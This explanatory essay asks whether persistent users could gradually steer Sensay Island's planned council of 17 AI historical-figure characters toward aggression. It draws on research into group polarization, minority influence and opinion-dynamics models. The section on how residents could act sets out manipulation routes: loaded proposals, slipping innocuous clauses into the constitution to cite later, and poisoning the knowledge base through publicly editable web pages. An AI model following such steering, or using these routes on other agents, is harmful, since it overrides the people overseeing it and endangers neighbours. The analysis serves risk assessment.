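# Can a few users gradually steer deliberating AI agents toward aggressive goals?

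## The question, a case that raised it, and the terms needed

Sensay Island is a micronation, a self-declared country without international recognition, on a small island in the Philippine province of Palawan. Its founder, the British technology entrepreneur Dan Thomson, wants a council of 17 AI characters to govern it. Each character imitates a historical figure and holds a post. Marcus Aurelius is president, Winston Churchill is prime minister, Sun Tzu is defence minister and Mahatma Gandhi is ethics adviser. Under the plan, people anywhere in the world can register as "e-residents" and submit proposals, which the characters debate and vote on.

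The plan raises the question of whether a few persistent participants could gradually move the council toward hostile or expansionist aims. The same question applies to any group of AI characters that takes suggestions from the public. In *He declared a new country governed by AI*, a CNN story of May 2026, Elizabeth McBride reports Thomson's remark that it would be bad "if it starts acquiring weapons and attacking neighboring islands", which he thought extremely unlikely. He said the biggest risk was the human input. Someone might suggest that the council should be "fierce, and powerful, and conquering", and a "Caesar-type character" might come in and try to capture more land. When asked to guess how that would go, he said he wouldn't know.

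### What exists and what is only planned

The island's only resident so far is a groundskeeper called Mike. In Tech.eu's September 2025 interview *Can algorithms rule better than humans?*, Thomson described the place as "basically one hut and a caretaker". About 12,000 people have registered interest in becoming residents. Early coverage reported that the island had been bought, but Thomson told CNN that he had a lease and development rights. He did not respond when CNN asked him to confirm the documents. The residency programme should open in 2027. Thomson hoped to begin a trial with e-residents in the summer of 2026, but no news outlet seems to have reported by early December that it had started.

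The characters do exist, at least as chatbots. Palamountain (2025), in *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation*, wrote that the public could talk to them on the project's website, and CNN put questions to the Churchill chatbot. Thomson also told Tech.eu that Churchill had beaten Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, in a vote for a seat, but he did not say who voted.

Accounts of how the council will decide differ. Thomson told CNN that under the constitution the characters put forward their points, review each other's, and then vote. According to the project's website, quoted in VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?*, each character gives its view and a "consensus protocol" then combines the views into a decision. The difference affects how many members someone pushing for conquest must persuade. If a simple majority decides, they need nine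 of the 17 votes. If a program writes a synthesis, one forceful contribution might influence the final text without persuading any other member.

The charter also provides for a Human Override Assembly of nine elected residents. According to VICE, it could step in against decisions that pose "existential risks" or fundamentally contradict human values. The Greek newspaper To Vima describes the assembly as already created, but there are no residents yet to elect it. Its remit is also poorly suited to stopping gradual steering, because small steps such as buying a patrol boat or surveying a reef that someone else claims probably would not trigger it, though a decision to invade a neighbour presumably would. The residents who elect the assembly would presumably include the people sending in the proposals.

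Piotr Pietruszewski-Gil, one of the project's managers, had argued that an AI government would not cross lines that human governments have often crossed. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that this was "an absolutely ridiculous claim." She pointed to AI products that had already done harm, including the Grok chatbot's image feature that "nudified" people, and to young people who had died by suicide after using such technologies. Her examples refute the idea that AI systems are safe by nature, but they don't show whether outsiders could gradually push a council of them toward aggressive goals.

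Nelson also objected to the claim of democracy. She argued that a single company with a single founder had set the whole thing up, and that any further mechanisms were "just kind of performative". Thomson replied that residents could nominate a replacement for any member of the cabinet and have it put to a vote. He said he would not really draw a line anywhere, even if the experiment ended with Stalin, Mussolini, Hitler and Genghis Khan in office. Eight months earlier, he had told Tech.eu that "obviously" nobody wanted an "AI Hitler". Ownership also matters technically, because whoever owns the characters can rewrite them directly and doesn't need to steer them gradually. The question is about residents because they don't have that access.

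### How an AI character works

Each character runs on a language model, a program that is trained on text and produces a reply to whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that someone has set up to pursue tasks, keep notes, take actions or talk with other agents. Its persona is the character its operator instructs it to play.

Training sets the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns text into a reply. Using the model doesn't change them, however long the conversation runs. The context, which is all the text the model reads before it replies, varies from one reply to the next. It usually starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far, any notes the software has fetched, and messages from other agents. To get the tenth reply in a conversation, the software resends the system prompt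 and the earlier exchanges, with the new message at the end. A company may later train a new model, perhaps partly on old conversations, but that is a separate process that users don't run.

Sensay's commercial chatbots, which it calls replicas, can get their character from a few settings added to an existing general-purpose model. In Sensay's *Getting started* documentation, the customer gives a replica a name, a short description and a greeting, and chooses the model, which is OpenAI's GPT-4o in the worked example. There is also a field for a system message. The island's council may be set up differently, but Sensay does not appear to have published those details.

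The launch announcement in Startups Magazine, *Sensay founder calls for AI shake-up in policymaking*, described each council member as "uniquely trained" on its namesake's writings and speeches. In *Getting deeper*, Sensay's guide to training, the word means adding text to a searchable store, and none of the steps described changes the model's weights. The software cleans the text and converts it into vectors, lists of numbers used to find passages on similar topics, and the replica draws on the store when it answers. A new entry normally takes about five minutes to process. In one example, the customer adds the sentence "The way to the stars is written in starlight", asks the replica what the way to the stars is written in, and gets the sentence back with the word "metaphorically" added.

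An AI Churchill built this way is a general-purpose model given a description of Churchill and some of his writings. The model's default behavior can show through. Thomson complained to Tech.eu that language models avoid controversial topics and won't swear. When CNN asked the Churchill character about Gandhi, whom the real Churchill despised, it replied that the two were "united by principles larger than our historical disagreements". That answer may have come from the persona, since Thomson told CNN that he wanted to leave out personal grievances, but it could equally have come from the underlying model's default politeness. Either way, someone who wants a conquering Churchill may have to overcome the model's defaults as well as the written character.

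The last term is memory. Nothing carries over from one session to the next unless software saves it. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in a 2025 post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." In an example from the manual for Convai, a platform for AI characters, a user mentions that blue is their favourite colour. With long-term memory on, the character can recall this in a later session; otherwise it retains nothing. Saved memory can be just a folder of text. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* (2026) interviewed an agent called ColonistOne, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and has memory files stored on its creator's computer.

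According to Sensay's reference page for Telegram chats, the software adds past messages to a replica's context and saves each new message, unless the customer switches this off. But *Getting started* describes a chat history as something between one user and one replica. If the council worked the same way, a resident could spend months telling Churchill to be fierce and affect only the replies that resident receives, because those messages might never be included when the council meets. Whether residents can steer the council this way therefore depends largely on which saved text goes into the context for its meetings, and Sensay has not made that clear.

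### How residents could act on the council

Thomson's worry about Caesar conflates a resident urging the existing characters to be conquering with a new, conquering character taking a seat. Voting in a new character is open selection rather than gradual steering, because the operator writes a new persona, everyone can see who has joined, and the existing agents don't change. It might well be the quickest way to a warlike council, but the defence against it lies in the rules for nomination and voting. Gradual steering could still contribute if it had already made the existing members more willing to vote for Caesar.

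Residents are meant to influence the characters by submitting proposals. A proposal has to enter the characters' contexts for them to debate it, and a resident can add arguments, flattery, invented threats or a string of precedents to the request. All 17 characters presumably read the same text. If they also run on the same underlying model, wording that sways one may sway several others for the same reason, before they exchange any messages.

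Once the debate starts, each agent's messages enter the other agents' contexts. A resident who has won over one agent might then have an advocate inside the council, and the other members may treat a colleague's argument differently from a stranger's petition. The resident then does not need to reach every member, so the question becomes how far one or two agents that hold firm can shift the others' positions.

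The last route is through traces in memory. Private chat histories are one candidate, subject to the doubt above, but the constitution is a better one. According to the launch announcement in Startups Magazine, the cabinet's decisions will be added to it after redrafting. If the characters read the constitution before each debate, as they probably must to govern by it, every successful proposal becomes part of the context for all later ones. A resident could get a harmless-sounding clause about "securing the surrounding waters" adopted one month and cite it as settled law the next. The knowledge base is another possible opening. According to Sensay's guide, an owner can add a web page to a replica's store and, optionally, have the software refresh it when the page changes. The guide's example is a Wikipedia article, which the public can edit.

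### The five links

For gradual steering to end in an aggressive decision, five things have to happen.

1. Input moves one agent. Text from a resident changes what at least one character argues for.
2. The move spreads. Other characters adopt it, because of the debate or because the same text worked on them too.
3. It goes toward aggression. A group can shift toward caution as easily as toward escalation, meaning a more hostile or more forceful action in a conflict.
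4. It lasts. The shift is still there in later sessions, when the resident is no longer pushing.
5. It changes votes or actions. Characters might talk fiercely for an hour and then vote to repair the jetty.

Turning a vote into action currently depends on people. Thomson told CNN that it was difficult to find an impartial person willing to follow every decision exactly. He expects this to become less of a problem as the AI gets its own crypto wallets and bank cards and can hire contractors.

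No published experiment seems to have tested all five links together, from a resident's text to an aggressive decision by a council. Researchers have tested them separately or in pairs, on human groups, on single models, in simulated councils and war games, and occasionally by accident in deployed products. Results for one link don't transfer to the whole chain. If, for illustration, each link held half the time and independently of the others, one attempt would succeed about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that resists a piece of text once will probably resist it again. Even so, the calculation shows why the question includes persistence and why a low success rate per attempt is only partly reassuring.

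If a resident asks the Churchill character for a speech in favour of seizing the next island and gets a rousing one, the character is playing a fierce part on request, as it was designed to. A disposition is a tendency to favour certain answers or actions across many situations, and one speech is no evidence that it has changed. Because the weights stay fixed, a changed disposition in an agent like this has to be stored in its context and saved notes. Deleting them should bring the old character back, but a council that never deletes its records would keep the changed one. The difference between playing a part and a changed disposition may hardly matter to the neighbours, because a vote for war counts the same either way, but it matters for working out what went wrong and how to fix it. One can test for a changed disposition by removing the request, giving the agent an unrelated problem such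 as a quarrel over fishing rights, and comparing its answer with that of a fresh copy that never met the resident.

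## Experiments on people: does discussion make groups more extreme or more hawkish?

Psychologists long expected discussion to make people more moderate. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light was moving. When they gave their estimates aloud in a group, the estimates moved toward the middle. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, points out that Sherif's participants never had to discuss anything or reach agreement. When researchers asked groups to discuss and agree, the results were different.

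### From risky choices to group polarization

In 1961, James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students 12 dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer with a secure job on a modest salary gets an offer from a new company that would pay more but might fail. Each student first answered alone, naming the lowest odds of the company surviving at which the engineer should accept. The students then discussed the dilemmas in groups of six until they agreed. On average, the groups chose lower odds than their members had chosen alone, which meant they recommended more risk.

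Other researchers called this the "risky shift", but on some dilemmas groups moved toward caution. In 1968 Stoner published new dilemmas, written so that widely shared values favoured the safe option, and groups became more cautious after discussing them.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the more general pattern in 1969, in an experiment that didn't involve risk. They asked French secondary-school students to rate statements about President Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then in groups of four that had to agree on each rating, then alone again. The students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their somewhat negative view of Americans became more negative. Much of the shift remained in the final private ratings, which suggests that the students weren't only going along with the group.

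In group polarization, a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned after the members discuss an issue. This differs from polarization into camps, where a group splits into opposed clusters. Moscovici and Zavalloni thought personal involvement also mattered. According to EBSCO's summary of the research, they expected polarization on topics that mean something to the members, and much less on tasks like judging the length of lines. It's hard to say what would count as personal involvement for an AI character.

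### Two explanations

The first explanation is that members hear arguments they hadn't thought of. If a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members know probably point that way, and each member knows only some of them.

Suppose three members of a council like Sensay Island's are deciding whether to buy a patrol boat. Each scores the idea by counting the arguments for it and subtracting the arguments against. All three know that fishermen have complained about poachers, which counts for the boat, and that the boat is expensive, which counts against. Each also knows one argument for the boat that the others don't. Churchill has thought of sea rescues, Sun Tzu of early warning, and Marcus Aurelius of a cheap second-hand boat for sale nearby. Before the meeting, each has two arguments for and one against, a score of +1. After the meeting, all three know four arguments for and one against,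 so each scores the boat at +3, even though nobody has flattered or pressured anyone. If sea rescues had been the extra argument for all three, they would have had no new arguments to share, and the scores would have stayed at +1.

The second explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as holding the admired view at least as strongly as their peers do. Someone who thinks of himself as bold and learns that the others are just as bold takes a bolder position so he can still see himself that way. By this explanation, the group can shift as soon as members learn each other's positions, even if nobody gives a reason.

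Psychologists argued for years about whether both persuasive arguments and social comparison were needed to explain polarization. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, held that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Their critics, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, thought that comparison motivated people to shift their views and that arguments made the shift easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis of 33 independent tests from 21 articles, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both contribute to polarization and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

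Members may also talk themselves into stronger views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people's views more extreme. The effect was larger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments.

If groups shift mainly because members hear new arguments, a resident trying to steer a council would gain more by supplying fresh reasons for expansion than by repeating their support for it. A council whose characters all run on one language model might also have fewer different arguments to pool than 17 people would, because much the same arguments may occur to all of them. The other main explanation, that members compare their positions with each other's, would matter only if an AI character adjusts its position on seeing where the others stand, and experiments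 on people can't settle that.

### Colorado and the deliberative polls

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes the best-known political demonstration, an experiment with 63 Colorado citizens in ten groups, mostly of six people. Some groups came from mainly liberal Boulder and the others from mainly conservative Colorado Springs. Every group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples.

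The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree with each other more. This polarization within groups widened the gap between the two cities. A later paper on the work, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), stresses that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike, which makes it unlikely that they were only going along with the group in public.

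Sunstein (2009) goes much further, calling enclaves of like-minded people a breeding ground for extreme movements and saying that terrorist networks often move otherwise ordinary people to violence this way. The Colorado experiment is weak evidence for that. It measured answers to policy questions after a short discussion, and nobody had to act on their answers. All the groups were also like-minded, so it can't show how the same people's views would have changed in mixed groups.

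James Fishkin's deliberative polls bring together people with differing views. He developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers poll a random sample and give the participants vetted and balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, the organisers poll them again.

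In 2019, the event America in One Room brought 523 registered voters together to deliberate for a long weekend. They rated 49 policy proposals before and after. At the start, Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of the proposals. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of those 26, and that 19 of these shifts were statistically significant. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, also put the same questions to a control group that did not attend. They found that the people who deliberated became much less polarized and came to dislike the other party less.

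Averaged over more polls, the effect is modest. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reanalyzed four large American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points, and the standard deviation of opinion overall fell by 0.13. The choice of topics may partly explain why the effect is modest. The parties started far apart on the 26 proposals from 2019, but 34 of the 65 proposals in the reanalysis were about AI chatbots, on which the parties may never have been far apart. The change also may not last. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of the Hoover Institution, participants in America in One Room ultimately went back to their old views, although they became more likely to take part in civic life.

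Several design differences could explain why discussion pushed people apart in Colorado and together in the deliberative polls. The groups in Fishkin's polls were mixed, had moderators to stop a few people from dominating, and received briefings with arguments from both sides. The Colorado groups worked toward a common answer, while a deliberative poll only asks each person for a private opinion at the end, which puts less pressure on people to agree with their group. The polls also last a weekend, which gives people more time to get to know each other than a single session does.

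A group's composition probably matters a great deal by itself. Vinokur and Burnstein tested this in two experiments with 455 undergraduates (*Depolarization of attitudes in groups*). Each group combined two subgroups of similar size that favoured opposite sides. The researchers reasoned that social comparison should drive the subgroups further apart, since members would want to outdo others on their own side, and that exchanging arguments should bring them together. The subgroups converged strongly. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

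The patrol boat example shows why arguments would have this effect. Suppose a group has four members. Two each know a different argument for the boat, and the other two each know a different argument against it, so they start at +1, +1, −1 and −1. After they share their arguments, each member knows two for the boat and two against it, and all four end at zero.

A council with both Gandhi and Sun Tzu on it looks more like Fishkin's mixed groups than Boulder's like-minded ones. But whoever submits a proposal also supplies what the council reads before the debate, and a resident who wants conquest has no reason to make that briefing balanced. The council could also be less varied than it looks if the characters have different voices but largely the same opinions.

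### Do groups make more hawkish choices?

None of these experiments was about aggression. The closest test is *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne. They ran three large experiments, each on a different habit of thought that other researchers had linked to hawkish choices, meaning choices that favor force or a hard line. Some participants decided alone. Others talked in online chatrooms, either in groups of equals who tried to reach a collective judgment or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided.

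Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, who have since repeated the tasks with simulated participants, set out what each one involved:

- The first task tested whether people take bigger gambles to avoid losses than to secure gains. Participants chose a response to an epidemic, described either in lives saved or in lives lost.
- In the second, something went wrong in a military setting, the number of deaths varied, and participants judged whether the other side had meant harm. The bias is to read a costly event as a hostile act.
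- The third gave everyone the same proposal but changed who had supposedly written it, to see whether people marked it down when it came from an adversary.

In each task, the bias is the difference between the answers to the two versions. In the classic epidemic problem, 600 lives are at stake. One plan saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people take the certain plan. When the same plans are worded as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most people choose the gamble.

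Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither groups of equals nor groups with a leader reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne said the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea for improving decision-making".

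This result is limited evidence about whether discussion makes groups more hawkish. Kertzer and colleagues compared the size of a bias across settings, and a group can be as biased as its members without being more warlike than they are. An effect that isn't statistically significant could also be real but small. However, in the epidemic problem, one wording puts most people on the cautious side and the other puts most of them on the risky side, so group polarization should push the two sets of groups further apart and make the bias bigger. Groups that are about as biased as individuals don't fit that prediction well.

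In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2024), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes asked individuals and groups to assess an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm and accept losses in a confrontation. Participants then received new information, including costly signals, which are actions such as mobilising troops that a bluffer would hesitate to take. Groups initially rated the adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and they changed their assessments less after receiving the new information.

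Whether that makes a group more dangerous depends on how it acts on the belief. A council that thinks its neighbour is determined might arm itself, or it might decide a fight isn't worth having. The slow updating would weaken the effect of later messages in a gradual attempt to steer the group, but it could also give a lasting advantage to a resident who supplied the first alarming description of the neighbours.

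Some evidence suggests that reflection calms people down, though it concerns individual thinking rather than group discussion. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition leads people toward retaliation, while careful, analytical thought tends to lead them toward diplomacy. They draw on an experiment with time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, texts by American officials from the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. If they are right, a group would become calmer to the extent that its members think harder, but discussion doesn't guarantee that they will.

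### Which way would a peaceful group move?

Group polarization moves a group further in the direction it already leans. If the three council members had each known a different argument against the patrol boat, pooling their arguments would have taken them from −1 to −3. A council that starts out peaceful should therefore become more peaceful as it deliberates. Discussion would hinder a resident who wants conquest until the council began to lean that way, and then it would help.

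Mock juries are the clearest exception to the rule. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. When juries set an award in dollars, it was systematically higher than the amount the median juror had favoured before discussion. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes it easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Discussion would then push awards upward whatever amount jurors favoured at first.

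By analogy with juries, security debates might have an asymmetry of this kind, because it is easy to say that a neighbour could attack, while someone arguing for restraint can seldom prove that it won't. This is a guess, and the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues don't show that groups are generally more hawkish than individuals.

The lean that discussion amplifies may also be broader than the group's view of the proposal at hand. Sunstein recounts that many of the Colorado conservatives were neutral about the climate treaty before they talked and strongly opposed it afterwards. They had no clear position on the treaty to amplify, but they had much else in common. Similarly, a council with no view on a disputed reef might still move toward claiming it if its members already shared a strong attachment to sovereignty or national honour.

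Records of real governments suggest that who dominates the discussion also matters. Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub, in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), assembled 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 decision-makers was. They found that conflictual choices became more likely as hawks increasingly dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own disposition. These are historical records, not an experiment, so a president who already expected conflict may have called in more hawks. But if the hawks did influence the decisions, a peaceful majority protects a group less than group polarization alone would suggest, and a few members who keep arguing for the same position could have more influence than their number of votes implies.

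## Experiments on people and mathematical models: how a persistent minority moves a group

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that group polarization isn't limited to risk. Moscovici also studied whether a few people can change a majority's views or behaviour by sticking to the same answer, an effect psychologists call minority influence.

Most earlier experiments had studied pressure from the majority. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latané and Wolf, 1981) reviews the best known, which Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. Several accomplices of the researcher gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participants gave the same answer about a third of the time. Moscovici put the accomplices in the minority instead.

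### The blue slides

In 1969, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed groups of six people, two of them accomplices, a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. The whole group first took a colour vision test, so the participants couldn't blame strange answers on colour blindness. *Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), reports that when both accomplices called every slide green, the real participants said "green" in 8.42% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in a control group without accomplices. When the accomplices said "green" for two thirds of the slides and "blue" for the rest, the figure was 1.25%, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Moscovici and his colleagues concluded that a minority gets its view adopted by being consistent.

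Only about one answer in 12 changed, so if the groups had voted on the colour of each slide, blue would have won almost every time. A follow-up by Moscovici and Lage in 1976 compared minorities with majorities. Two consistent accomplices grouped with four participants produced 10.07% green answers, while four consistent accomplices grouped with two participants produced 40.16%.

Moscovici was more interested in a second test, which each participant took alone afterwards, naming the colour of disks that ranged from blue to green. People who had sat with the consistent minority called some disks green that others called blue, and this was more common among those who hadn't said "green" in front of the group. Moscovici took this as a sign of conversion, a private change of mind that people don't show in public. But in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, Moscovici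 and Personnaz (1980) admitted the results were "not entirely convincing", because participants who had heard "green" many times might simply have started using the word.

Repeating one answer also worked less well than varying answers in a pattern that seemed to make sense. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, some accomplices always said "green", while others said "green" for the bright slides and "green-blue" for the dim ones, or the reverse. The accomplices who followed a pattern drew more "green" answers from participants and seemed more confident. Gabriel Mugny found something similar with political messages. A minority that declared itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme generally got less open agreement than one that was "rather" in favour on some themes. According to Butera and colleagues, a few studies found that people moved away from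 the position of a minority they saw as rigid and dogmatic.

If AI characters respond as people do, a resident who demands conquest in every message is probably less likely to steer them toward aggression than one who always argues for a stronger coastguard, gives reasons that fit the case and concedes other points.

### What survived later tests

Moscovici and Personnaz tried to show that a minority could change what people actually see. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, while a green slide leaves a reddish-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz paired each participant with an accomplice who called a blue slide green, and told the participant that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier participants had agreed with the accomplice. Participants' afterimages shifted toward reddish-purple only when the accomplice seemed to be in the minority.

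Later experiments did not support the finding. Sorrentino, King and Leo failed to replicate it in *The influence of the minority on perception*, and saw the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Doms and Van Avermaet found that both minorities and majorities produced a shift. The original slide let through a lot of green light, so participants who looked harder at it after hearing a strange answer might have seen a different afterimage. Martin tested this with a purely blue slide in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1995), and the afterimages shifted in the opposite direction, whether the accomplice represented a majority or a minority. After further attempts to replicate the finding, published under the same main title in 1998, Martin questioned whether the method could test Moscovici's theory at all.

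These failures concern perception. The evidence that minorities can change opinions is better. In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, summarise what they found:

- Compared with people who received no message, those who heard from a minority showed small to moderate agreement with it. The amount was about the same in public and in private.
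- Agreement was greater on indirect measures, where people hardly notice the link between the question and the message. If a minority argues that corporations are mainly to blame for pollution, an indirect measure might ask whether individuals are.
- Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct questions, in public and in private. On the indirect measures the two did not differ.

Moscovici was right that minorities have more influence than people openly admit, but wrong to expect majorities to produce only outward agreement. Wood and colleagues think people hold back from direct agreement because they don't want to side with a deviant group, even in their own minds. Studies that presented the minority as an unusual social group found less direct than indirect agreement. Studies that described it only by a number, such as 18% of the population, found about the same amount of both.

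It's unclear whether an AI character has anything like this reluctance. If it doesn't, the council might resist a resident's arguments less than people resist a fringe group's. The arguments could also have an indirect effect. For example, a council that rejects a proposal to seize a reef might still become more willing to buy the patrol boat.

### Tipping points

In the slide experiments, the minority changed a few of the other participants' answers, and then the session ended. If people who switch go on to influence others, a small initial change could spread to the whole group. Researchers call members who keep stating one position and never change it a committed minority. The tipping point is the minority size at which this spread begins.

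*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used a different name.

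The five groups with a committed minority below 25% all kept the old name. On average, only 6% of their ordinary participants were using the new name in the last round. The largest of these minorities was 21% of its group. In the other five groups, the minority was between 25% and 31%, and 72% to 100% of the participants adopted the new name. One pair of groups differed by a single accomplice, and only the group with the extra accomplice switched to the new name.

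Seven years earlier, *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) had found a much lower tipping point in a mathematical model. Each simulated agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker tells a random listener one of its opinions. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, it adds it. If it already does, both agents keep only that opinion. Everyone starts with B except the committed agents, who hold A and never change.

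When committed agents make up just under 9.8% of a very large population, about 65% of the population continues to hold only B. Just above 9.8%, everyone ends up with A. In smaller populations, the committed agents always win eventually because they are the only ones who can't change. The time this takes grows exponentially with population size below the threshold, but only logarithmically above it. For a group of 17, it may not take very long even below the threshold.

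### Why the thresholds differ

The main reason is probably how often a member must hear the alternative before switching. In the model by Xie and colleagues, an agent that holds B can switch to A after hearing A twice in a row. Centola and colleagues found that their participants behaved more as if they remembered about the last 12 rounds and chose the name most likely to match. Suppose 10% of a group is committed to a new name and everyone else still uses the old one. The chance that a person's next two partners both use the new name is 1 in 100, but the chance that at least seven of the last 12 did is only about 1 in 20,000. If 25% of the group is committed, the chance of at least seven in 12 rises to about 1 in 70, and each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

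The simulations by Centola and colleagues show the same dependence on memory. Longer memories raise the tipping point, though it stays well below half the group even when people remember more than 100 interactions. Other details of the group matter too:

- *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on such models, reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when some individuals are more committed than others.
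- Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, generalised the model with two extra settings, including one for how firmly agents stick to an opinion. There were still thresholds.
- *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) allows many opinions instead of two. The more divided the uncommitted agents are, the smaller the minority needed to win them over.

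Given the result about divided groups, a bloc that always wants expansion may need fewer members if most of the council is split between neutrality, trade and isolation than if the council is united for peace. This complicates the case for a varied council, even though people with different views moved closer together in Fishkin's deliberative polls.

For the 17 characters, a 25% threshold would mean five committed members and a 10% threshold would mean two. Neither number is a good estimate, because the thresholds come from situations where people have little reason to resist.

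### Why a name is easier to overturn than a moral view

Nobody in the naming experiment had a reason to prefer one name for a face over another, and the payments gave everyone a reason to switch once they expected their partners to. Centola and colleagues point out that emotional and psychological commitments can make people more resistant to change. When they added a bias toward the established name to their model, the minority needed to overturn that name was only slightly larger. But even with this bias, players in the model mainly try to match each other. Someone who thinks invading a neighbour is wrong has a reason to vote against an invasion however many colleagues vote for it.

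Xie and colleagues likewise describe their model as suited to opinions that people lose little by changing, or change without thinking. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment closer to a real social norm, in which the group's preferences changed gradually and people had to weigh the benefit of deviating against the pressure to conform. A resident who only repeats a demand adds to the pressure but gives the members no new reason to want what the resident demands.

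An AI council could still resemble the naming game more than a human parliament does. Xie and colleagues suggest that their model may fit agents who try to influence each other but also want the whole group to agree. The "consensus protocol" on Sensay's website might give the AI characters a similar aim. If the system prompt tells them to reach agreement, they could follow that instruction by giving way to a colleague who never changes position.

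### A model in which members keep an anchor

The naming models treat an opinion as something an agent either holds or doesn't. Another family of models puts opinions on a scale, which suits gradual steering better. In the simplest, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member's next view is a weighted average of the views it hears, and the weights show how much attention it pays to each person. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, the member's own starting view:

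next view = a × (weighted average of what it hears) + (1 − a) × (its own starting view)

*Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) calls *a* the member's susceptibility to social influence. A member with *a* = 0 never moves, while setting *a* = 1 removes the anchor and gives DeGroot's averaging. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes the anchor as the continuing effect of past influences on the group, or as a prejudice. For an AI character, the closest equivalents are probably the model's training and the system prompt, which the software sends again before every reply. Researchers have since fitted models of this kind to AI agents, but made-up numbers are enough to show how the anchor works.

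Let 0 stand for complete opposition to expansion and 1 for complete support. Seventeen identical members start at 0. One persistent voice stays at 1 and gets a share w of each member's attention, and the rest of the attention goes to the members themselves. If the members are all at x, the average of what each one hears is w × 1 + (1 − w) × x. The starting view is 0, so the anchor adds nothing, and the next view is a × (w + (1 − w)x). The members stop moving when the next view equals x, which happens at

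x = aw / (1 − a(1 − w))

If the voice counts the same as each of the 17 members, w is 1/18. Three such voices together get 3/20.

| Susceptibility | One voice (w = 1/18) | Three voices (w = 3/20) |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even three voices hardly move the council when a = 0.5, but a single voice moves it all the way when a = 1. So, at least over this range, how firmly the members stay anchored matters more than how many people are pushing.

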